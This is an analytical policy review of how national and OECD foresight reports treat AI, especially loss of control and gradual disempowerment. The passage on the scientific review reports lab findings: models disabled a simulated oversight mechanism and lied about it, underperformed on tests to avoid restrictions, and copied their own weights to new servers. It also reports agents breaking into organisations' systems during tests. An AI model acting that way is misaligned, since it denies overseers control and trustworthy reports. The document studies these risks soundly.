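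CSIRO's short description of the "Increasingly autonomous" trend concerns discovery and use in industry, though the name would also suit a discussion of loss of control. This emphasis is natural for a science agency whose own researchers use AI and whose readers include companies deciding whether to invest in it.

Sitra, a public fund that answers to the Finnish parliament, listed nature, wellbeing, democracy, the economy and competition for digital power as its five megatrends in 2023. AI belongs mainly to the last. Calling the trend a competition for power connects technology to politics, because a competition has winners and losers. A Finnish town that buys its school software from a foreign company could lose control to that company even while the software works as intended. A different contract or a European supplier might solve that problem, but neither would help if the software itself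 stopped following instructions.

| Exercise | Where AI sits | Links to other trends | Control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, *Global Trends 2040* (2021) | A section of the technology chapter, then a factor in power, propaganda and war | Drawn step by step for war, mostly asserted for ageing and climate | "Runaway AI" as a low-probability threat, and pressure to automate military decisions |
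| Canada, *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) | One of 35 disruptions, in the top ten | Some links between disruptions explored | "AI runs wild" mainly means that society and its rules cannot keep up |
| Australia, *Our Future World* (2022) | A megatrend of its own | Separate from the wider digital megatrend | Absent from the short description of the megatrend |
| Finland, Sitra's megatrends (2023) | Mainly within competition for digital power | Tied to politics through the question of who holds power | Mainly a matter of which people and companies have control |

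## What have the OECD's experts concluded about the possible futures of AI?

The OECD's experts consider a wide range of futures plausible. By 2030 the most capable AI systems could be much like those of 2025, or they could match or surpass people at most mental tasks. The OECD's list of ten priority risks, which draws on a survey of its experts, includes misalignment, a competitive race between developers and the concentration of power. The list has no separate entry for loss of control, and the experts disagree about how much attention that risk deserves.

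### The Expert Group on AI Futures

In March 2023, as part of an initiative on global existential risks, the OECD held a closed workshop where its staff questioned a few leading AI technologists about emerging risks (OECD, 2023). Four months later it announced a standing body, the Expert Group on AI Futures, which its AI policy and foresight teams run together.

In the group's founding note, the OECD asked members to identify milestones in the development of advanced AI, its medium- to long-term benefits and risks, and policies that could shape it. The OECD also wrote that views differ on whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but that experts broadly agree governments should plan for it well in advance. Members informally advise the OECD's working party of government delegates. They meet under a confidentiality rule, and the OECD publishes summaries that do not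 attribute remarks.

The group's three co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who directs a research centre on AI that is compatible with human interests; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, an official in the German chancellery. According to the OECD, 32 people from outside its staff took part in the September 2023 meeting. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk. Researchers and campaigners who work mainly on present harms, from bodies such as the AI Now Institute and Access Now, also attended, so the group was likely to disagree about loss of control.

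### How the experts rated 131 items

According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), staff proposed a questionnaire at the first meeting to help set the group's priorities. Members then suggested and checked items, and the survey began in August 2023. It listed 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions.

Members scored each item from 0 to 10 on importance and on actionability. Importance meant how important it is that governments focus on the item, and the OECD told members to weigh both the size of an effect and its probability. An 8 meant that the item was among the most important issues for governments. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years, assuming the political will. A 5 meant that success might be partial or unusually expensive, and a 10 meant near certainty of almost complete success.

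The two scores place each item in one of four groups:

| | High actionability | Low actionability |
|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | Policy opportunities | Heightened attention needed |
| **Low importance** | Nice to haves | Not high priority |

If members gave a rule that developers must report serious accidents 7 for importance and 9 for actionability, it would be a policy opportunity. A guarantee that future AI systems will always accept correction might get 9 and 2, which would put it under "heightened attention needed". Some members worried that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority, and the OECD agreed to explain the difference.

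The OECD also calculated the variance of the scores for each item, which measures how much members disagreed. An average can hide this disagreement in a Delphi survey. However, a single score for importance cannot show whether members disagree about how bad an event would be or how likely it is.

The OECD's meeting summaries do not include the number of experts who answered. It cannot have been much above 65, since the OECD put the group's membership at "more than 65" in June 2024, after a year of growth. The OECD reported 166 participants from its wider network of experts in a later survey on risk thresholds.

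Some members criticised the survey as too long. Others pointed out that it asked much more about the impact of AI than about its speed, which matters because a society has more time to respond to gradual change. Some also suspected that people favour what they already know, which might explain why members rated risks somewhat higher than benefits.

By June 2024 the OECD had reduced the list to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. It then chose the ten most important of each for its report, which therefore includes almost half of the benefits but about a quarter of the risks and 15% of the policy options.

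### The ten priority risks

The OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* on 14 November 2024. A summary on its website, the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, lists the risks in this order:

1. More sophisticated cyberattacks
2. Manipulation and disinformation
3. Competitive races, in which companies and countries put speed before safety
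4. Misaligned objectives
5. Excessive concentration of power
6. Incidents and disasters in critical systems, such as hospitals and electricity grids
7. Invasive surveillance and loss of privacy
8. Governments' inability to keep up with technological change
9. AI systems whose decisions people cannot explain or hold anyone accountable for
10. Worsening inequality

The OECD does not explain how it ordered the risks, so misalignment's fourth place in the list may not mean that it ranked fourth in the survey. The OECD describes misalignment as the difficulty of specifying objectives that fully match what people intend. Its example is a system that screens job applicants and learns from past hiring data to repeat old patterns of discrimination. It says misalignment could do more harm as AI becomes more autonomous, with "possible catastrophic consequences", but does not describe the steps between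 unfair hiring and a catastrophe. The report's abstract names five of the ten risks as examples, and misalignment and competitive races are not among them.

The entry on power covers the few companies, based in a few countries, that dominate AI research and computing. According to the OECD, some experts argue that such companies could turn their control of the market into political power, and potentially into authoritarian rule by a very small number of people.

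The OECD's list of risks has no entry for loss of control, although several entries describe conditions that could lead to it. A developer racing its competitors might skip tests that would have revealed a misaligned objective. If nobody could explain the system's decisions, the fault might stay hidden until the system was running part of an electricity grid. The OECD makes only one of these connections explicit, writing that opaque systems can make many of the other risks worse.

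Three of the OECD's ten recommended policies directly address risks 3 to 5. The OECD recommends that governments agree on global safety standards to keep competition from encouraging unsafe practices, fund research on alignment and related problems, and prevent excessive concentrations of power. The other seven policies include clearer liability rules, bans on certain uses and risk management throughout a system's life. These measures mostly aim to prevent failures, and none is a plan for stopping a system that no longer follows instructions.

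The OECD is more specific about the benefits of AGI than about its dangers. It cites estimates of the economic gain from AI that range from 1–7% of world GDP by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over decades if someone creates AGI. Neither estimate is reliable enough to use in a budget, but if the OECD can report a speculative number for the gains from AGI, it could also have reported the range of expert estimates for the dangers.

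### Futures to seek and futures to avoid

OECD staff also used the survey as material for scenarios. They took the 20% of items that members had rated most important in the early results, kept those in the top half for actionability, and used them to list desirable and undesirable futures. The desirable futures include controlled release of high-risk models, strong technical tools for safety, and widely shared benefits. In the undesirable ones, international competition drives "a race to the bottom" on safety, malicious people often misuse AI, or AI concentrates power in harmful ways.

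In November 2023, members worked with scenarios based on these lists, looking for policies that would lead towards the good futures and away from the bad ones. Unlike morphological analysis, this exercise starts from an outcome and works backwards. It helps with choosing policies but is less useful for stress-testing them, because good policy is part of what defines the good futures. For example, a minister cannot use a future with strong international cooperation to find out how a national law would work if cooperation failed.

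The method also tends to exclude dangers that governments can do little about. If members rated a risk 9 for importance and 2 for actionability, it could not appear in either list. None of the undesirable futures involves people losing control of AI. The closest are futures without governance of high-risk models or without technical tools for safe AI. The meeting summary omits the scores, so readers cannot tell whether the experts considered loss of control unimportant or merely hard to prevent.

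By November 2024, the OECD had reported that the scenarios were a key input when its Global Strategy Group, a forum for senior officials from member countries, discussed the future of global AI governance. It is harder to establish what the officials did with the scenarios afterwards.

### The dispute over AGI and loss of control

The disagreement became clear in June 2024, when the OECD asked members what the group should do in its second year. Several wanted a separate programme of work on AGI. They asked what would happen if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some experts and company leaders had predicted, and how people could keep control of such systems.

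Others urged restraint, and some thought AGI already received too much attention from both pessimists and enthusiasts. One member argued that large technology companies often encourage discussion of AGI to attract funding, and that narrower systems could cause tremendous problems anyway. Another proposed starting with the risks best supported by evidence.

Both sides have a point. Evidence is a sensible basis for choosing between risks that have already caused harm, such as fraud and biased hiring, but a poor one for comparing them with a risk from systems that do not exist yet, because there will always be less evidence for that risk until it is too late to prevent it. But a group that meets for 90 minutes every few weeks cannot study every imaginable danger.

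The co-chairs and OECD staff suggested studying the disagreement itself, for example over loss of control, so that policymakers could understand the different positions. In November 2024, one expert proposed publishing the distribution of members' opinions instead of seeking consensus.

In its publications, the OECD has usually attributed the concern to others and then qualified it. In another text from 2024, it writes that "some experts" believe alignment problems could lead to humans losing control of AGI, then adds that the plausibility of AGI is disputed and that many future risks do not require it. This accurately describes a divided group, but the OECD does not indicate how many experts are on each side or what evidence would change their minds.

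The dispute depends largely on how capable AI will become and how soon. At the November meeting, one expert stressed that the group had to understand the technology before it could predict its effects. The discussion led to two proposals, one for scenarios of what AI systems will be able to do and one for scenarios of how those abilities would affect areas such as healthcare, education and energy. The first proposal became the OECD's main foresight paper on AI.

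### Four trajectories to 2030

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four ways AI could progress. Using evidence up to October 2025, they reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and extended past trends. The Expert Group then reviewed the result. Because this is a working paper, it gives the authors' own views, not the OECD's official position.

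In the first scenario, Progress Stalls, AI systems still make things up and need detailed instructions and checking. In the second, Progress Slows, they are useful assistants for well-defined work. In the third, Progress Continues, they can run a software project with little supervision, though they cope less well with the physical world. In the fourth, Progress Accelerates, they match or surpass people at mental tasks and work towards broad goals that they can revise themselves.

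The OECD's experts define each scenario with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities on nine scales, each running from 1 to 5. Level 5 is roughly human performance. The OECD published a trial version of the indicators in 2025, based on the best systems of late 2024.

| Indicator | Late 2024, and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
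|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own reasoning, for instance by noticing a mistake halfway through a calculation. Robotic intelligence is the ability to act independently in a natural environment, which requires most of the other abilities at once.

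The indicators let a planner ask about specific abilities instead of how good AI will be overall. A care home that hopes to replace retiring staff needs AI that scores high on physical manipulation and social interaction, while an insurance office depends more on language and problem solving. To allow for uneven progress, Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each scenario. In one, "Digital-Only AI", AI has strong mental abilities but its physical abilities are as limited as they are today. The insurance office could then need fewer staff, while the care home still could not fill its posts.

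The last two variants are AGI, with a score of 5 on every scale, and superintelligence, which scores above 5 on seven of them. The OECD's experts call both speculative but treat them as plausible by 2030. This is a much stronger claim than ESPAS or the US National Intelligence Council made, and the experts also describe the abilities involved.

### What the task lengths mean

A second measure makes the scenarios more concrete. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at least half the time, measured in the hours or days a human expert would need. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

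| Scenario | Software task in mid-2030 | Assumption | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | The 2025 length doubles once | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | 24 days | Doubling continues at its current rate | Computer chips over five decades |
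| Progress Accelerates | More than a month | Each doubling comes 10% faster | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

The figure of 24 days can be roughly reproduced. The starting task length is about two hours, and it has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would double eight times between October 2025 and mid-2030, reaching 512 hours, or about 21 days. Rounding probably explains the difference. However, these appear to be 24-hour days. A programmer working eight hours a day would need about three months for such a task, so the scenario may be more dramatic than its description, in which AI does work that takes a person "roughly a month".

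Software is also one of AI's strongest areas. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI succeeds at least half the time on scientific reasoning tasks that would take an expert a day, but when controlling a computer it reaches that rate only on tasks that would take an expert about three minutes. A ministry that planned from the software figure alone would expect too much of AI in other jobs.

On this measure, Progress Stalls already looks out of date. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least four times the length in that scenario. Progress could still stall, but from a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

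### The evidence for and against each scenario

Much of the disagreement is about scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data with more computing power. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and their performance has improved fairly predictably. But this is a pattern in past data, and it may not continue.

Hobbs and colleagues support the Progress Stalls scenario with signs that scaling has begun to bring smaller gains than developers expected. Since 2024, companies have also trained models to reason step by step on problems whose answers a computer can check. The gains from this training may not carry over from mathematics and coding to subjects where answers are hard to verify. They argue against a complete halt because researchers will probably find at least some new methods in five years, and even disappointing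 scaling should bring small improvements.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how hard it is to tell whether progress is slowing, because the answer depends on the measure. On a public website where people compare answers, users did not prefer GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o. Yet it scored 99.6% on a competition for school mathematicians, against 42% for GPT-4o. Users may have disliked GPT-5's cooler tone, or they may rarely ask questions difficult enough to reveal the difference.

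The Progress Slows scenario is plausible because growth is becoming so expensive. Each generation of OpenAI's main models has used about a hundred times more computing power than the one before. Yet from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Investors also seem to expect further returns. Goldman Sachs projected that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, though some of that pays for serving existing customers.

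The case for the Progress Continues scenario is based on estimates that developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4 by 2030, before electricity becomes a serious limit. The main argument against it is that more computing power may not fix some weaknesses of AI systems. For example, these systems do not build up knowledge from everyday use as people do, and they tend to lose track of long tasks.

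The Progress Accelerates scenario depends heavily on AI speeding up its own development. By December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of American programmers' Python code. An AI system from Google DeepMind has also improved some of the algorithms used to build AI. Trials have found mixed effects on productivity. In one, developers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In another, experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had saved them time. Even large gains in programming productivity might do little to speed up research if scientists had to wait for electricity or chips to run their experiments.

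### "Plausible" without probabilities

The paper concludes that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios" and gives no probabilities, but its interviews with experts suggest that the four scenarios are not equally likely. Asked what level of performance to expect in 2030, the experts described something close to Progress Slows or Progress Continues. Some also considered superintelligence plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match people even over several decades. All had low confidence in their predictions.

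The experts' judgments point to the middle two scenarios, which is useful to a minister who can make only one plan. But the sample is small, with only nine experts. Eight work at universities and the other works at the UK's AI Security Institute. None is listed as an employee of an AI company, which gives them some independence from commercial interests but may also mean that they had not seen the newest systems before release.

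The OECD's foresight unit had already prepared a forecasting exercise in 2024 with a company called Hypermind, in which members of the Expert Group and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predictions, would estimate the probability of future benefits and risks. Similar estimates for the four trajectories would have been rough, but they would have shown whether the experts gave Progress Accelerates a 2% or a 20% chance, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

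### Capability without consequences

The paper covers what AI can do and leaves most of the effects to later work. It does not estimate how many jobs would disappear in Progress Continues, or describe how an army would use the systems in Progress Accelerates. The UK's *AI Scenarios 2030*, by contrast, combines AI capability with factors such as who has access to it and how it affects jobs. The second proposal from November 2024, for scenarios of AI's effects on particular sectors, would help fill this gap.

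Hobbs and colleagues examine how other trends affect AI, whereas most general trend reports concentrate on how AI affects everything else. The best example is electricity. Training the largest model of 2030 might require about 6 gigawatts, compared with around 20 gigawatts for all American data centres at the time of the estimate. Water can also be a constraint, and concerns about its use temporarily halted a data centre project in Chile. Geopolitical division could slow AI development by cutting developers off from chips and talent, or speed it up by prompting governments to invest more at home.

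The scenarios also describe how much people would still do. In Progress Stalls, people supply detailed instructions and check the results. In Progress Slows, they review important decisions, and in Progress Continues, they set general directions and limits. In Progress Accelerates, AI systems have about as much autonomy as people and collaborate with them "where necessary". In this order, the scenarios resemble the stages of gradual disempowerment, but the OECD presents them as gains in ability. The experts interviewed pointed out that the amount of human involvement is partly a design choice, so people could still supervise a capable system.

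A sudden loss of control is even harder to find in the scenarios, because the indicators measure ability and barely cover goals. An AI system that managed a port and could reason, plan and negotiate as well as an experienced director could score 5 for problem solving whether it accepted an order to shut down or found a way around it. The indicators come closest to capturing this difference in an ethics component within robotic intelligence. An official who wants to know whether highly capable AI would remain under control therefore has to add that question to the scenarios.

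### Later use

The OECD states that the trajectories paper contributed "empirical foresight" to the International AI Safety Report 2026. That report is an expert review for governments that originated in an international declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, and it includes its own account of loss of control. The trajectories paper supplied a range of capabilities for 2030, a necessary starting point for assessing future risks.

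The two publications are closely connected. Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the Safety Report's writing team for discussions and comments. Bengio, who presented a draft of the first Safety Report to the Expert Group in 2024, was also one of the nine experts they interviewed. If both describe the same range of futures for 2030, these are not two independent findings.

The OECD has added at least three papers to the same series since February, the latest on 7 October 2026. Its page for the trajectories paper does not mention revised scenarios, so the published ones still start from the AI systems of 2025.

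## How seriously do the reports take loss of control, and why do they differ?

Most general trend reports either leave out loss of control or mention it without explaining how it could happen. The exception is the US National Intelligence Council, which describes the steps by which automated warfare could lead to it. Some reports solely about AI go no further. For example, the OECD's scenarios for 2030 vary in what AI systems can do, but not in whether people could stop them. The fullest accounts come from an international scientific review and a Brussels think tank.

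### A five-step scale

The reports describe the danger in different words, so a common scale helps to compare them:

1. Absent: the text does not mention that people might lose control of AI.
2. Named: the text mentions loss of control, or misalignment as a risk, but not how it would come about.
3. Explained: the text gives a mechanism, so a critic can dispute a particular step.
4. In a scenario: people lose control of AI in one of the futures that planners can use for stress tests.
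5. Tied to signs and responses: the text covers both what would show the danger growing and what people could do about it.

Each report's rating is the highest step it reaches. To reach step 5, a report must include warning signs as well as responses, because a response alone doesn't help officials decide when to act. The European Commission's report therefore stays at step 2, although it recommends a code of practice for the most advanced models.

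The table includes two entries for comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science for governments and makes no policy recommendations. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios.

| Report | Type | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Strategic Trends* (UK, 2024) | General | 1 | The concern is that laws will lag behind AI |
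| *Our Future World* (Australia, 2022) | General | 1 | The short description covers discovery and use in industry |
| Sitra's megatrends (Finland, 2023) | General | 1 | The contest for control is between people and companies |
| OECD trajectories to 2030 (2026) | AI-specific | 1 | The scenarios vary ability, not obedience |
| ESPAS, Noonan and colleagues (2024) | General | 2 | One sentence, no mechanism |
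| European Commission (2025) | General | 2 | Misalignment and a response, no mechanism |
| *Disruptions on the Horizon* (Canada, 2024) | General | 2 | More in the title than in the description |
| OECD priority risks (2024) | AI-specific | 2 | Misalignment, without the steps to a catastrophe |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK, 2026) | AI-specific | At least 2 | Both forms are among the risks, but control is not one of the six uncertainties |
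| *Global Trends 2040* (US, 2021) | General | 3 | A mechanism for war only |
| Özcan and colleagues (2025) | AI-specific, think tank | 4 | Copies of an AI agent that nobody can recall |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | Scientific review | 5 | Test results as signs, and research on countermeasures |

These placements are judgements, and an overlooked passage in a long document could raise one of them. The order is still surprising, because the oldest report in the table, the American one, is at step 3, while one of the newest, the OECD's paper on trajectories, is at step 1.

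### A scenario in which AI cannot be recalled

The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and whether one developer or many lead, and each has two endings. Even the slowest scenario, Plateau, has an ending in which AI systems cannot be recalled. In 2027 a fictional company, OmniAI, publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of a capable AI agent, with protections against misuse. A research collective breaks the protections that December. Criminals then use uncensored copies to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. Governments hastily ban publishing such models, but nobody can withdraw the copies already online.

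The agents in this story do what the criminals want, so the cause is misuse rather than misalignment. For everyone else, the result is much the same as loss of control, because no government or company can correct the agents or switch them all off. A city could use the story to test whether its services would survive such an attack. The ban in the story does not arrive in time, and a legislator could test whether a real one would.

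Another scenario, Big AI, is closer to gradual disempowerment. People come to rely on a few companies' AI systems for planning, writing and companionship, and some see this as a loss of agency. In one ending, even governments cannot challenge the companies.

The web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also describes one way people could lose control of the AI systems themselves. Developers oversee their models with methods such as human feedback, but these methods may fail as the models become more capable. Competition between companies and between states makes this worse by rewarding superficial fixes.

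The Centre chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so they are poor evidence of how likely loss of control is. But they show that a foresight team can include loss of control using the same morphological method that government teams use.

### Five hypotheses about the gap

Several features of general trend reports might explain why they cover loss of control less than the Centre or the scientific review does. The five explanations below are hypotheses based on the reports' contents and how teams produced them, not on testimony from the drafters.

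The need for consensus may explain why the two EU reports differ on loss of control. If every institution can strike out a sentence it dislikes, reports that need more institutions to agree should make fewer contentious claims. Nine bodies agreed on one sentence about loss of control in 2024, and the Commission went further a year later, writing in its own name. But the need for consensus doesn't explain why the British Ministry of Defence, which also wrote in its own name, left the subject out.

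The ESPAS network was also willing to publish on other uncomfortable subjects, including an unconstitutional change of government in an EU member state, which Noonan and colleagues call "a remote possibility" but still think worth addressing. The scientific review is harder to explain with this hypothesis. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, nominated members of its advisory panel, yet it has a separate section on loss of control. However, the panel gave only technical feedback, and the independent writers had full discretion over the text. So the number of institutions involved may matter less than whether they can veto parts of the text.

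One explanation is that some teams see AI as a tool for states and firms, which would lead them to write a lot about misuse, rivalry and monopoly and little about losing control of it. This fits more of the general reports, including those from Britain, Finland and ESPAS, than any other explanation does. But it is nearly circular, because a team that never questions whether AI can be controlled has by definition treated it as a tool. The way the British and American teams built their scenarios is better evidence. Both started from questions about world order, so they treated AI as something for states to compete over or regulate.

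The Commission contradicts the hypothesis by listing misalignment alongside misuse. The American account of war is also an exception, because it treats AI as a tool throughout but still describes a loss of control, in which commanders under time pressure hand their decisions to AI.

**Slow revision** may explain part of the difference, since a team that revises its report every four to six years will miss recent developments. Newer and more frequently revised reports should then say more about loss of control. The Commission's annual report does say more than the earlier ESPAS report, but the other dates fit this explanation badly. The Bletchley Park declaration of November 2023 named "issues of control" among the risks of advanced AI five months before ESPAS published its report and ten months before the Ministry of Defence published its own. Long drafting times might explain why ESPAS said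 less, but they cannot explain why the American report already described a mechanism for loss of control in 2021.

If teams treat loss of control as a wild card, it should appear in a short list of catastrophes, with a low probability and little explanation. "Runaway AI" in the American report fits this description almost exactly. But ESPAS put its sentence on loss of control under present-day observations, and the Commission included misalignment in its recommendations. Canada's report was mainly about disruptive events.

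This practice also cannot explain why the reports neglect gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of control that has no event to put on the list. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as caused by many AI systems, with no single defining event.

General teams may say little about loss of control because specialists cover it. If so, the specialist work should be thorough, and general reports should refer readers to it. Specialist work does now exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. The UK government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the scientific review, so the Ministry of Defence could reasonably leave the topic to colleagues.

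But ESPAS cites no source for its sentence on AI "taking over", and in 2021 the American team had no such international review to defer to. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, after most of the general reports in the table. Division of labour may therefore justify brief coverage in future reports better than it explains brief coverage in past ones. It also leaves a gap, because Bengio and colleagues restrict their section on loss of control to the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human control. They leave the passive kind, in which people rely on AI too much, partly to a section on human autonomy. If the general teams also leave the passive kind to specialists, nobody covers it fully.

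### Is a brief mention enough?

There is a reasonable case for covering loss of control briefly, and much of it comes from the scientific review by Bengio and colleagues. They define loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions must hold together. The systems must be able to undermine control, they must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them where they can do damage.

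The evidence on ability comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would restrict their deployment. In one study, a model copied files to new servers after being told that the files were its own code and weights. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but an instruction to succeed at all costs encourages extreme methods. Models that behaved this way typically failed in basic ways or got caught. They also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

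The evidence on tendency concerns how training can go wrong. In one experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old place. Neither failure was dangerous, but both matter because the developers had not intended them and a more capable system could pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

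People decide how AI systems are deployed. A system with access to cloud computing and permission to spend money has opportunities to escape human control that a customer service chatbot lacks. Restricting access and permissions would reduce the danger but also the benefits, which firms under competitive pressure may not want to give up.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems do not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, but find too little evidence to determine whether today's behaviour would develop into such a risk. Some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time. Someone drafting a general report could reasonably give this disputed future danger only a few lines, because heatwaves already kill Europeans and war has returned to the EU's borders.

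The weak point in this case is that Bengio and colleagues assessed the systems that existed before February 2026, while a general trend report looks ahead to 2040 or 2055. They also wrote before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. RAND and Centre for Future Generations (2025) estimate that AI could plausibly match people at most economically useful mental work between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, with substantial uncertainty. That window falls inside the period that ESPAS covers, so today's systems are an incomplete guide to that period.

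Disagreement among experts is also a poor reason for a foresight team to say little about loss of control, because it makes the subject a critical uncertainty, and scenarios are meant to explore those. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. A team could turn each of these into a question with two outcomes, without deciding which side is right.

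A report with other risks to cover can reasonably give loss of control less space than climate change, but at least one scenario in a set of five should include it, especially as preparation might take years.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Much of the evidence above concerns AI systems that resist control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any such resistance. They apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as to AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned, in their sense, if it broadly produces what people want. The argument has six premises:

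1. Large social systems such as the economy, culture and the state are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees this. A customer can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all earn something from supplying it. Markets have also supported human trafficking.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because the systems need their labour and thought. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse an order.
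3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer has a substitute, and people without wages have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can afford to ignore them more.
4. Some systems already reward results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. A company that earns money from addictive videos could use AI to make them more addictive.
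5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. Firms that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them automate further.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. In the milder version, they remain comfortable but decide little. In the extreme version, they cannot afford land, energy or food in a very rich economy.

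The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise, because without it one could object that a healthy state could correct a bad economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the correction may only move the problem from the economy to politics. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can eat, but they now depend on the state, which no longer needs their taxes. If it later stops listening to them, they will no longer have the leverage they once had over it.

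The six premises require AI to become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, but none requires a sudden leap in what AI can do or a plan by any AI system. Early evidence on jobs is mixed, and the change described in the third premise has barely begun, if at all. Bengio and colleagues report that studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment. Other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. Some economists also expect new kinds of work to appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation.

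The comparison with oil states has limits too. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a windfall. The premise may still hold, because Norway needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and there has not yet been a state that could do without them in all three roles.

The most detailed published objection to accounts of gradual loss of control is that they overlook resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that these accounts treat technology as driving events and society as passive, and that they include only feedback loops that make matters worse. He says they describe people sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict has accompanied many earlier technologies. Jedlička also thinks that expectations matter as much as facts. A bank can fail because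 its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could similarly produce mass movements or political upheaval before AI has replaced many people. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

This is a good criticism of how smooth the story is, but it overlooks part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and regulation, and they explain why each would weaken as AI spreads. They add that limits on AI would sacrifice some of its economic value, so companies would try to evade them and countries without limits would pull ahead. But they do not work out what happens while people still have leverage. Workers, voters and soldiers might change the outcome if they resist early, but probably cannot if they wait until their cooperation is no longer needed. The dispute is therefore largely about timing. Jedlička's alternative is not necessarily safer, since severe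 social conflict could also do great damage.

### Could trend reports detect the slow form?

If timing matters, somebody has to notice the change early. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each system. In the economy, they would track the shares of income that go to labour and to AI, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed material people still create. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and AI's role in law, policy and security.

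General trend reports seem well placed to do this because they already cover work, government and culture, and return to the same subjects in each edition. The European Parliamentary Research Service identifies connections between sectors as one of the two main themes of the 2024 ESPAS report. AI safety specialists are less likely to have twenty years of figures on taxation or voter turnout to hand.

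However, the change could fail to show up in the usual indicators, or even improve them. ESPAS reproduces a framework for judging democracies on representation, rights, the rule of law and participation, which includes credible elections, an effective parliament, independent judges and low corruption. A country could do well on all of these while AI systems drafted its laws and advised its ministers on every vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect the milder form of disempowerment to bring less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services.

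A trend report in 2035 might have a chapter on work showing that wages have fallen from 60% to 45% of national income, while state payments have kept households comfortable. Its chapter on government might show record satisfaction with public services, and its chapter on democracy steady turnout. Together, these findings would describe people who depend more on the state while the state depends less on them, even though each chapter read separately would show either a manageable problem or good news. Telling whether this was gradual disempowerment would also require knowing who prepares the decisions and whether officials ever overrule the AI system's advice.

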